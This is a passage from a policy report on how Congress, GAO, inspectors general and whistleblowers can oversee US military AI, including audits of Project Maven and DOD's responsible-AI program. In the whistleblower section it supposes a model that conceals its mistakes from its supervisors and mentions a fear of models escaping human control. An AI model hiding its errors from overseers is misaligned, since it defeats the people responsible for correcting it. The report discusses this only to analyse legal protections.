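If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the comptroller general can send a written demand to its head, who has 20 days to describe the record and explain the refusal. If GAO still cannot see the record, it can report the refusal to the president, the attorney general, Congress and others. After another 20 days, it can sue in federal court in Washington. If GAO sent DOD a written demand for a targeting model's test logs on April 1, it could sue in mid-May at the earliest, and the case could last much longer.

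Some records are beyond the reach of a lawsuit:

- records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence
- records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO
- records for which the president or the budget director certifies that disclosure could substantially impair government operations, provided that they also fall under one of two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act

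Those two exemptions cover certain internal communications and law enforcement records. A log of error rates would fit neither well, because it mostly records facts. An evaluator's memo advising against deployment could fall under the exemption for internal communications, because it gives advice before a decision. The certification must include a full explanation of the reasons for it, and neither official can delegate it. GAO can also subpoena some records from companies, subject to the same exceptions.

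GAO tested its right to sue in *Walker v. Cheney*, where it sought the records of an energy policy group led by Vice President Dick Cheney. GAO argued that section 716 covered the vice president. In December 2002 a federal judge dismissed the case because the comptroller general lacked standing (a sufficient legal stake to sue), and GAO did not appeal. Congress responded in 2017 by amending section 716 to explicitly authorize GAO to sue for records and to direct courts to recognize that authority. The amendment strengthens GAO's position, but Congress cannot remove the Constitution's limits on who may sue.

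Section 716 lets GAO sue for records but not for interviews. When auditing an AI system, GAO may also need an engineer to explain which version a log describes or why testers excluded some images.

### Classified and restricted reports

When a draft contains classified or sensitive information, the audited agency reviews it and marks what GAO must protect. GAO can then issue a restricted report to Congress and a public version without the protected details. For its first audit of DOD's AI strategies and inventory, GAO issued a restricted report dated February 16, 2022, and a public version on March 30.

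Another GAO report, published on February 17, listed the restricted one by title and number. Congressional staff who read the public report could learn that a fuller one existed and ask for it. This helps them more than an unexplained omission would, though they still need permission to read the restricted version.

Restrictions can also make it harder to check whether an agency has acted on GAO's recommendations. GAO tracks its recommendations in a public database but leaves out any that the agency considers classified or sensitive. If GAO told DOD in a classified report to retest a model in snowy conditions, an outside researcher could not look up whether DOD had done so, and the committees would have to ask GAO.

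### Intelligence programs and Directive 114

GAO's access is weakest in intelligence, which uses some of the most advanced military AI. Intelligence agencies argued for years that the law giving the intelligence committees their oversight role excluded GAO from that oversight. Gene Dodaro, who then led GAO, objected that neither the law's text nor its history supported the agencies' position, as quoted in testimony to Senate appropriators by McClanahan (2023), a national security lawyer. Dodaro also said the agencies' resistance had "greatly impeded" GAO's work for the intelligence committees and jeopardized its work for other committees, including Armed Services.

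In a compromise, Congress let the director of national intelligence, who oversees the agencies that had resisted GAO's audits, decide how much GAO could see. The U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021) required the director to write the access rules in consultation with the comptroller general.

ODNI's Directive 114, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), directs agencies to cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible." It forbids them to refuse categorically or to withhold information only because the national intelligence budget funds a program. If an agency cannot provide what GAO requests, it must look for an alternative, such as a less sensitive document. The agency must justify a final refusal in writing.

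But the directive also says that agencies should generally not give GAO information for audits of "core national intelligence capabilities and activities" if the information falls within the intelligence committees' purview. Those activities include collection, analysis, analytical techniques, counterintelligence and funding. Agencies may never give GAO information on covert action or on intelligence sources and methods.

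A model that finds missile launchers in satellite images could easily count as an analytical technique. If the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes such images for DOD, used one, GAO could probably find out whether the agency had enough trained staff to oversee it. But the agency might refuse to provide the model's error rates, and GAO could not sue for them if the president had designated the activity as foreign intelligence. The intelligence committees could still request the error rates directly, but they would have to examine them without GAO's auditors.

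The directive did widen GAO's access somewhat. In *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*, FAS welcomed the possibility of a larger role for GAO. In *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016), it cited a 2014 Senate hearing on the agencies' contractor workforce as an example of GAO's revived role. McClanahan was less impressed and described the directive as a reluctant admission that GAO had some authority. Both views fit the directive's text, since the number of contractors is an administrative question, while a model's accuracy is closer to the core activities that the directive protects.

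The 2011 directive appears to still be in force. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3308*, the director can amend it after consulting the comptroller general but must send any change to Congress. The change normally takes effect 60 days later, so Congress would have time to object before most new restrictions took effect.

### The reports of 2022 and 2023

GAO's early audits showed Congress how little DOD knew about its own AI. For a report published on February 17, 2022, auditors obtained information from more than 20 DOD organizations and four companies. They found that most AI for combat and related missions was still in development. DOD's first inventory listed 685 AI projects as of April 2021, including 232 in the Army and 215 in the Navy.

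That inventory left out classified projects and those funded through the operations and maintenance budget, because software could not read the budget documents for either. It also did not show what each project was for or how much of its cost went to AI. The inventory's total is not comparable with the 378 use cases that DOD had reported by February 2026, because one project can have several uses. The lower figure therefore does not mean that DOD has less AI.

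The report also shows the risk of relying on interviews. Research officials told GAO that DOD was only starting to explore deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and was not yet using it. But Maven had used deep learning to find objects in images for several years. The officials may have meant something narrower or may not have known what another part of DOD was doing.

In the March 2022 report, GAO made seven recommendations on DOD's AI strategy, inventory and division of responsibilities, and DOD agreed with all of them. In December 2023, GAO director Alissa Czyz said all seven were still open, according to DefenseScoop's *Government watchdog prepares to assess Pentagon’s revamped AI strategy*. GAO has since closed six. In the seventh, GAO recommended that DOD define which organizations are responsible for what when they collaborate on AI. In August 2026, DOD officials estimated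 that they would finish the necessary documents by April 2027.

GAO may close a recommendation even though the underlying problem remains. It asked DOD for a plan to complete its AI inventory and closed that recommendation after DOD sent a high-level roadmap to the White House budget office, but DOD's count of AI use cases was still incomplete in 2026. GAO closed another recommendation, on bringing users to a shared AI development platform, after DOD dropped the platform and adopted alternatives.

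In June 2023, GAO reported that DOD had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. In December, it found that DOD could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. DOD partly agreed with three recommendations. In 2024, it said it would label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 but needed more money to finish the work. As of September 2025, DOD had sent GAO no further information.

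| Report | Recommendations | DOD's initial response | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategies and inventory, March 2022 | 7 | Agreed with all | Six closed, one open |
| AI workforce, December 2023 | 3 | Partly agreed with all | None closed, one partly addressed |
| Responsible AI, October 2026 | 2 | Agreed with both | Both open |

### The October 2026 report on responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is DOD's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. It rests on five ethical principles from 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memo added six priority areas, called tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. CDAO provides guidance, and the military services and agencies carry out most of the tasks. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy changed the emphasis by specifying, according to GAO, that responsible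 AI should use models free from company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

In its report on the fiscal year 2025 defense bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review this program. GAO surveyed ten parts of DOD: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about one AI use case. These included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps toward a goal. EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gave the main results.

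| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Applying DOD's governance tenet to the use case | All ten had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or started to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps |
| Requirements that match the responsible AI tenets | Four said their use case had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it and three did not know |
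| Operational risks | Six had identified some and four had not |

The answers are more reassuring about committees and guidance than about the systems. Any military AI system almost certainly has operational risks, so the four offices that had identified none had probably not finished looking or had not started. GAO did not rank the ten cases by danger, although a missing risk assessment matters much more for target recognition than for software that sorts invoices.

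In written answers, a Marine Corps respondent said that DOD's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The lack of transparency conflicts with DOD's principle of traceability, which requires personnel to have an appropriate understanding of how a system was developed and what data it uses.

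GAO also found that the Responsible AI Working Council, the main forum where staff from across DOD work on such problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while it built its own oversight structure. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

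A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including an AI ethicist, for the office responsible for the program, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganization that followed CDAO's move in August 2025, when it began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

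GAO recommended that CDAO write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering DOD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. DOD replied by email that it agreed with both new recommendations, but it set no completion date. DOD can easily write a charter, but its promise to address the staff shortage is less convincing because its officials had told GAO that they did not expect to fill the positions.

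### Two years from request to report

GAO worked on the audit from September 2024 to October 2026.

| Event | Date | Months since the audit began |
|---|---|---|
| Audit begins | September 2024 | 0 |
| Survey opens | June 12, 2025 | 9 |
| Survey closes | August 14, 2025 | 11 |
| Hegseth issues the new AI strategy | January 9, 2026 | 16 |
| Last updates to the use case summaries | March 2026 | 18 |
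| GAO publishes the report | October 14, 2026 | 25 |

The survey answers were 14 months old when they became public. They predated Hegseth's strategy by almost five months, so they do not reflect his order to field new commercial models within 30 days. The case summaries are more current because GAO updated them through March 2026, but that was still seven months before publication.

The delay reduced the report's influence on legislation. The committee asked for the audit while writing the fiscal year 2025 defense bill. Congress had passed that bill and the next one by the time GAO published the report. The fiscal year 2027 bill was still unfinished, but both chambers had written their versions months earlier.

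Committees may have learned some of the findings before the report was published. GAO's rules provide for briefings on status and preliminary results during a mandated audit. If GAO told the Senate Armed Services Committee in early 2025 that the council had stopped meeting, the committee could have asked DOD why. But other members would have had to wait for the report, which came out more than a year after the council resumed meeting.

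GAO has not explained how much of the 25 months it spent on its own work and how much it spent waiting for DOD. Committees could ask GAO to deliver survey results within 60 days of collecting them, before it finishes its analysis.

### What a survey of officials can establish

Officials are good sources on whether an office has a rule, a budget or enough staff, but they are less reliable on how a model behaves unless someone has measured it and they have seen the results. Seven respondents said that their systems' outputs would be continuously monitored. This could mean that analysts check a sample every day or that a program records outputs that nobody reads, and the respondents' statement does not include the number of errors found.

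The sample is also too small to support an estimate for all of DOD, as GAO warned. Even if GAO had picked the ten use cases at random, seven positive answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93% for the true share. GAO instead chose one case from each of ten organizations, and those cases may not be typical.

Officials have a reason to make their programs look well run, so their admissions deserve more weight than their assurances. The three who said they did not know whether monitoring would happen were probably telling the truth. Their answers show that at least three use cases had a gap in oversight or an official who was poorly informed about it, and either problem would justify a follow-up.

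GAO would have to examine evidence from a model itself to learn about its behavior. It already has a method for this in its 2021 accountability framework, developed with help from 23 experts, which sets out questions and procedures for auditors on governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under the framework, agencies should define performance measures, assess both the system's parts and the whole system, and record what they did when monitoring found a problem.

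For the missile-launcher detector, auditors could request the test logs, confirm that the tested version matches the one in service, and recalculate the error rates in snow and in clear weather. They could then compare the results with what DOD told Congress. Christle did something similar with the A-12's cost reports in a day or two. Such an audit would cover fewer systems than a survey, but a committee could choose the systems by risk, starting with software that selects targets. GAO would need staff with machine learning skills and the right clearances, and DOD would need to have kept the logs.

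### Access disputes in 2025 and 2026

GAO's audits depend on agencies cooperating, and some have become less willing to do so. GAO's leaders told staff in May 2026 that they had faced "significant access issues" since Trump returned to office, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). They named the White House budget office, three cabinet departments and the Small Business Administration as particularly uncooperative, but did not name DOD.

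GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told the staff that agencies had denied GAO access outright. Some argued that GAO lacked authority because a ranking member, which in this Congress means a Democrat, had requested the audit. The statute gives this argument some support because it mentions requests from committees but not from individual members. But the comptroller general can also start an evaluation independently, and access under section 716 does not depend on who asked for the audit. GAO's main AI reports avoided the problem because committees had ordered them. Democrats will also be able to make requests as House committee chairs from January 2027.

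DOD's record of cooperating with GAO is mixed. GAO published *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* in April 2026, its review of the testing office in June and its report on responsible AI in October, so the department was still providing a good deal of information. But officials can make an audit much less informative by declining interviews, even if they don't refuse records. When GAO studied the effects of a senator's 11-month block on military promotions, it approached 12 generals, admirals and civilian leaders, and none would talk. The auditors had to rely partly on public statements.

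Resistance to GAO predates Trump. In 2024, GAO complained that the Education Department under President Biden regularly delayed information, and members of Congress had to intervene. Emmanuelli Perez told NOTUS that GAO was still getting what it needed for most of its work, though more slowly. This claim is hard to check because GAO does not track how many audits run into access problems. A count by agency, with the length of each delay, would help the defense committees see whether access to information at DOD was getting worse.

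Delays also cost money, since auditors who wait for records take longer to finish each job. House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's fiscal year 2026 budget by almost half, but Congress did not adopt the cut. The cut would have forced GAO to drop or narrow many audits, and detailed examinations of AI systems would have been among the more expensive to keep.

Dodaro, the comptroller general who told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the budget office was cooperating less than before, has retired at the end of his 15-year term. When an agency refuses to provide information, the comptroller general decides whether to report the refusal to Congress or sue the agency. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates for the job, but the president chooses the nominee, subject to Senate confirmation. The long term protects a comptroller general from pressure after taking office,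 but it also lets a president install someone reluctant to sue who would still be in office three presidential terms later.

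## Inspectors general and whistleblowers

The Defense Department's inspector general works inside the department, has a legal right to its records, and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. The office can therefore examine intelligence programs that the Government Accountability Office, which has to seek information from outside, may be unable to see. It also takes complaints from staff and contractors, who may notice that an AI system is failing long before the failure appears in an official report.

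### Powers and the secretary's veto

The president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent. In most departments, the head supervises the inspector general but cannot stop an audit or investigation. Every six months, the inspector general reports to Congress through the secretary, who can add comments. If the inspector general warns the secretary of an especially serious problem, the secretary must forward the warning to Congress within seven days. The October 2025 memo on contacts with Congress exempts the inspector general's office.

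DOD's inspector general can subpoena witnesses from outside the government after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. A contractor's engineer, for example, might have to explain why testers excluded certain images from a test. The inspector general cannot subpoena federal employees to testify, however, and has to rely on their duty to cooperate. GAO can sue only for records.

The office is weaker than its counterparts elsewhere in one important respect. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the secretary controls any audit or investigation that needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, some criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. If the secretary decides that national security requires it, the secretary can forbid the inspector general to start or finish such work, see the information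 or issue a subpoena.

If the secretary of defense stops an evaluation, the inspector general has 30 days to notify the armed services committees and other committees, and the secretary has another 30 days to give them reasons. If Hegseth stopped an evaluation of a targeting model on March 1, the committees might not learn of it until March 31 or hear his reasons until April 30.

Almost any serious study of military AI could fall under this rule, since targeting software uses intelligence and serves operational plans. But the inspector general's office has evaluated Maven at least three times, so the subject alone has not kept it away. The notice also makes a formal veto politically risky, though it would not reveal less visible pressure, such as an inspector general choosing an easier subject to avoid a fight.

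### Evaluations of Maven

The earliest Project Maven evaluation, from November 2019, is classified. It led the DoD Office of Inspector General to examine the project's contracts in *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022). Evaluators reviewed four contracts and an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University, which DoD had awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. They read work statements, progress reports and invoices, and interviewed officials remotely because of the pandemic.

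The DOD inspector general's office found that the Project Maven team had monitored its contractors well, meeting them every week and inspecting the algorithms' performance in each round of testing and fielding. But the team had not written down its methods, so they could have been lost when staff left or the project moved to another part of DOD. The office recommended that the team document them, and closed the recommendation before publishing its report because the team had produced written procedures and a guide to buying AI.

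The evaluation established that someone was checking the algorithms, but not how well the algorithms worked. DoD OIG noted that it had used no computer-processed data, so it did not recalculate an error rate. It relied partly on evidence from the program itself, whose chief was also the technical monitor for all the contracts. The public copy omits several passages about what the contractors delivered and how the team inspected it. A legislator without access to the full report would learn that Maven's managers were diligent, but not how often the software missed a vehicle.

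The next evaluation covered Maven's move to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in December 2022. DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024) gave notice of the evaluation on September 9, 2024, and the DoD and NGA inspectors general issued the classified report 17 months later, on February 10, 2026.

The NGA inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) briefly summarizes a classified evaluation of Maven. The evaluators judged that NGA had made significant progress in using Maven and supplying it to the rest of DOD, but found that it had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to develop first or for standardizing them. They recommended that NGA write one, with milestones and a plan for sustaining the software. The summary has no performance figures. The classified report may have some, but its stated objective was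 to assess how effectively NGA had integrated and fielded Maven, which evaluators could do without testing the models.

The two offices disclosed different amounts. The public record of DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* lists a single recommendation, whose text reads only "Report is Classified". (DoW OIG is also called DoD OIG and has used both names since September 2025.) NGA's inspector general printed what appears to be the same recommendation in full. A committee that finds text withheld in one inspector general's records should look for the agency's own version before assuming that the contents are secret.

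### Other reviews of AI

CDAO took over the non-imagery parts of Maven, which have received less attention. DoD OIG originally planned to evaluate the AI products that CDAO bought and developed, but it narrowed the evaluation to strategy and policy because basic documents were missing. A charter setting out CDAO's responsibilities was due in June 2022 but was still a draft two years later, partly because the office that publishes DoD policy was short of staff. CDAO finished the charter after the OIG's report, according to Federal News Network.

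The inspector general had a reasonable case for starting there, since it is hard to hold an office accountable before anyone has defined its job. But the change left the products unexamined. The inspector general's office promised only to "consider" evaluating them later, and no such evaluation appears among its announcements from May to August 2026.

| Report or project | What the inspector general examined | Evidence about model performance |
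|---|---|---|
| Maven, November 2019 | Classified | Not public |
| AI data and technology, June 2020 | Governance and data security | None in the published findings |
| Maven contracts, January 2022 | Monitoring of contractors | None; evaluators did not test the algorithms |
| Language technology, August 2023 | Its use by DOD's intelligence agencies | Not public |
| CDAO, November 2024 | Strategy and policy | None; products dropped from the study |
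| Maven at NGA, February 2026 | Integration and fielding | None in the public summary |
| Follow-up, announced June 2026 | Progress on earlier recommendations | None planned |

The 2020 audit made the most technical finding, that four DOD components and two contractors had not consistently applied the security controls that protect AI data from theft or tampering. These lapses could also affect performance, because someone who can alter a model's training data can change its behavior.

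DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) will check how DOD has responded to five earlier reports. Two are classified, and two others mainly concern quantum technology. The follow-up could show whether NGA has written the process it lacked, but NGA could satisfy that recommendation by completing the document even if the software had become less accurate.

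Other AI projects are narrower or less public. In autumn 2025 DoD OIG (2025) listed an evaluation of AI in the medical prescreening of recruits. Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML* reported a joint study of AI in signals intelligence, the National Security Agency's (NSA) work of intercepting communications and other electronic signals for DOD. The study's outcome does not appear to be public. The June 2026 follow-up does not include the study, so it was either unfinished or had left no open recommendation that the office wanted to check.

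Some announcements reveal even less. In June 2026 DoW OIG (2026) announced an "Evaluation of a Classified Program" with a classified objective. NGA OIG had three projects of this kind under way in March, including an alert about the agency's support for targeting. Any of them could involve AI. Congressional staff with clearances can ask about these projects, and they can infer even from a bare title that someone found a reason for a review.

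None of these limits comes from a lack of legal power. Like GAO, the inspector general could recalculate Maven's error rates from its test logs. The office bases its projects on legal mandates, earlier findings, hotline complaints and requests, according to DoD OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Oversight Plan* (2025), so Congress can request such a study or require one by law.

Legislators may get faster results by requiring an evaluation in law than by requesting one. Senators asked for a study of domestic military deployments on October 17, 2025, and DoW OIG announced it more than six months later, on May 4, 2026. The FY2026 NDAA, signed on December 18, 2025, required an audit of foreign-based contractors' access to DOD's cloud systems, and DoD OIG (2026) announced that audit in three months. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern. A law can also require evaluators to measure a model's error rates,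 which would prevent them from reviewing only its paperwork.

### The January 2025 dismissals

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including Robert Storch at DOD. A 2022 law requires the president to notify Congress 30 days before dismissing an inspector general and to give detailed reasons specific to that person, but Trump did neither.

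Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that the dismissals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the eight because Trump could give Congress 30 days' notice and then dismiss them again. The ruling leaves the notice rule with little force, although the 30 days would have given a committee time to ask Storch which investigations were open and whether anyone in DOD wanted them closed.

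Storch's deputy, Steven Stebbins, was acting inspector general for most of 2025, and Trump nominated Platte Moring, a lawyer, as the permanent replacement. Long vacancies were already common, and the office had a confirmed head for only about 25 months of the nine years before Storch's dismissal. Trump removed an acting inspector general, Glenn Fine, in April 2020. Storch took office in December 2022 as the first confirmed inspector general since early 2016, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Inspector General Outlines 83 Planned Projects*.

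An acting head can lose the job at any time, which might discourage unwelcome findings. Yet in December 2025 Stebbins published a critical report on Hegseth, who had shared details of planned strikes in Yemen over the messaging app Signal. The chair and ranking member of the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested the investigation. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement, and the investigators had to rely on a magazine's published copy for many of the messages. The case shows that the office could still investigate the secretary, but also that it depends heavily on federal employees agreeing to talk.

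The dismissals did not end the joint evaluation of Maven, which began under Storch and finished more than a year after he left. In an earlier semiannual report, NGA's inspector general reported no attempts by the agency to interfere with the office's independence between April and September 2025. Any loss of independence would more likely affect which projects the office starts, which is hard to detect from outside because inspectors general do not announce the evaluations they decide against.

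### Lawful routes for people with secrets

Inspectors general also depend on insiders who know what to report. An engineer who sees a contractor remove images of snowy scenes from a test set could save evaluators months of searching. But unauthorized disclosure of classified information is a crime, so the engineer needs someone who can lawfully receive the report, as well as protection from dismissal.

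| Route | Who can use it | Can it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| Military whistleblower law | Members of the armed forces | Yes, if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific |
| "Urgent concern" procedure | Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies | Yes, if it is a serious problem in an intelligence activity |
| Contractor protection, 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Employees of DOD contractors and subcontractors | Yes, on the same terms as the military law, but not for intelligence work |

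Inspectors general receive far more messages than they can use. In six months, NGA's office reviewed 4,089 contacts, which produced 143 actionable complaints and referrals, or about 3.5%. A warning about AI could easily be lost in that volume if the person sorting the messages does not understand why a contaminated test set matters.

Fear of exposure also discourages complaints. Title 5 forbids an inspector general from revealing an employee's identity without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable, and it bans reprisals. In September 2025 Hegseth told senior officers that there would be "no more anonymous complaints". The confidentiality rule still applies to people who give their names, but it may offer little protection in a special access program with 30 members, where colleagues could guess who complained.

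Secrecy agreements can also discourage complaints. In 2024 the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) reviewed whether the agency's agreements included the "anti-gag" statement that employees' promise of secrecy does not cancel their right to report wrongdoing. NGA has since added the statement to all its current agreements.

### "Urgent concerns" and the 2019 complaint

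A 1998 law created the urgent concern procedure for people working in intelligence who want to report classified problems to Congress. An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. It can also be a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or a reprisal for reporting an urgent concern. Differences of opinion about public policy do not count.

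The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The inspector general then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, so it should reach Congress within 21 days. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee can still contact the committees after giving notice and following instructions for protecting classified information.

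The procedure failed in 2019. On August 12 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it on August 26 to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department and did not forward the complaint within seven days.

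Justice Department lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president's phone call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Atkinson disagreed, and on September 9 he told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed but did not describe it. The House committee subpoenaed Maguire, the press reported the dispute, and Congress received the complaint on September 25, more than three weeks late. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

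Atkinson's letter mattered most because without it the committees would not have known there was a document to demand. But the Justice Department's narrow reading would also be a problem for complaints about AI. If an analyst learned that officials had given the intelligence committees a false error rate for a model that finds missile launchers in satellite images, the complaint would fit the definition well. If the same model chose targets for a drone, the agency could argue that the failure was part of a military operation rather than an intelligence activity. Even a successful complaint goes to the intelligence committees, while the defense committees control most of the spending on weapons.

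### Contractors' staff and dangers that break no law

Section 4701 of title 10 is the more relevant law for an engineer at an AI company. It forbids DOD contractors and subcontractors to punish employees for reporting certain problems to a member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, GAO or several other recipients, including managers responsible for investigating misconduct. The problems include gross mismanagement of a DOD contract, gross waste, abuse of authority, violations of law related to a contract, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which need not involve any violation.

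An employee who suffers a reprisal complains to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency's head then has 30 days to decide whether to order a remedy such as reinstatement. If the head refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue.

Suppose an engineer finds that a new model sometimes conceals its mistakes from the people supervising it. The company decides to supply it to DOD anyway, and no law or contract term requires the company to disclose the result. The engineer's report to the inspector general has a good chance of being protected if the model will help control weapons near civilians and the engineer has test results showing how often it conceals errors. A report based on a general fear that future models will escape human control is much less likely to be protected. In cases under the similar law for federal employees, courts have considered how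 likely, imminent and severe the harm is.

Section 4701 also does not apply to intelligence agencies or to what their contractors' employees discover while working for them. A separate law protects those employees if they report to approved recipients, but it gives them weaker ways to enforce their rights. Section 4701 does not protect employees of a company with no DOD contract or subcontract, even if their research will soon reach the military through another firm.

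Disclosing company secrets carries a separate risk. Federal law protects a person who gives a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Our engineer suspects no violation, so this protection may not apply, and the company could threaten to sue over the test results. State law offers some further protection. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who warn federal authorities of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

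### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any company, whether or not the company works for DOD. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor.

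The bill protects reports of security vulnerabilities and "AI violations". A security vulnerability is a weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin stresses in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. But they would need a reasonable belief, so a sincere one might not be enough.

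This would explicitly cover national security dangers and protect the engineer even if the employer had no DOD contract. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to waive the engineer's rights or force a retaliation claim into arbitration. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation. The claim would begin at the Labor Department and could move to a federal court, with a jury, if the department took more than 180 days.

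But under the definition, a danger becomes an AI violation only when someone fails to respond to it properly. An engineer who reports a worrying test result on the day it appears may not be protected, because the company has not yet failed to respond. Covering reports of the danger itself would remove the incentive to wait.

The bill also has no procedure for classified information. It protects only a "lawful act", so an engineer who emailed classified test results to a member's uncleared aide would commit a crime and lose protection. Congress could fix this by specifying a secure way to report to the inspector general and to cleared staff on the defense committees. The Labor Department would also need a way to handle classified evidence, since an engineer might need the test results to show that a danger was specific.

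AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes other changes to strengthen the bill. Courts could order a halt to retaliation once there is reasonable cause to believe it has happened, and employers could not use confidentiality agreements to discourage reporting. The changes would also protect whistleblowers who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. That protection could help with an unclassified commercial model, but for classified work it would conflict with criminal law, and an engineer who misunderstood the difference could go to prison.

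The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and the House has a companion version. NWC, a whistleblower advocacy group that supports the legislation, lists both as pending. Like the unfinished NDAA, they will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

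## Information held by AI companies

DOD can use a commercial AI model every day without holding the developer's records of how it was built and tested. A company engineer who reports a bad test result to Congress may therefore be revealing something DOD has never seen. Legislators who want those records must get them from the company or make DOD demand them in its contracts.

### What DOD receives and what the company keeps

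Most customers of a commercial model send it text or images and get an answer back, but never receive the model itself. DOD often buys AI in much the same way. In an April 2026 study of federal AI purchases, GAO found that most of the contracts it examined closely were for services rather than products.

| Information | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The company, even if the model runs on a classified network |
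| Training data | The company |
| Results of the company's own tests | The company, apart from what it publishes or the contract requires it to deliver |
| Failures that other customers report | The company |
| DOD's questions and the model's answers | DOD, if it keeps logs |
| What the military did with an answer | DOD |

Because DOD and the company each hold part of the information, neither may be able to explain a failure alone. For example, a model might summarize a long surveillance report and omit the sentence identifying a building as a school. DOD's logs would contain the report and the summary. The company might have test results showing that the model often loses details from long documents. An investigator would need both to determine whether the omission was a rare error or a known weakness.

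Companies may also know little about how the military uses their models. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian school, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

Congress does not need everything on the list. Committee staff could do little with billions of weights, and holding a copy would create a serious security risk. Test results and incident logs are much smaller, and a specialist can read them.

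### Data rights and commercial licenses

Data rights are the government's license to use, copy and share the technical data and software that a contractor delivers. For items developed specially for the military, DOD's procurement rules base the license mainly on who paid for development.

| Who paid | Usual license | Whom DOD can share it with |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Unlimited rights | Anyone |
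| The government and the company | Government purpose rights, normally for five years and then unlimited | Other agencies, and contractors working for the government |
| The company | Limited rights for technical data, restricted rights for software | Mostly people inside the government |

For commercial software, DOD normally accepts the license the company offers its other customers, unless that license conflicts with federal law or does not meet DOD's needs. This rule would usually cover a chatbot that a company built with private money and sells to the public, so DOD could use the model but would have little right to look inside it. If DOD then paid the company to adapt the chatbot to military documents, it could get strong rights in the adaptation but only an ordinary license for the original chatbot.

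A license covers only what the company delivers. DOD could negotiate unlimited rights in a model's test results and still never see them if the contract did not require the company to deliver them. The best time to ask for them is before DOD awards the contract, when the company is still competing for the work. DOD has failed to do this with older weapons, and GAO has linked missing data rights to higher maintenance costs and lower readiness.

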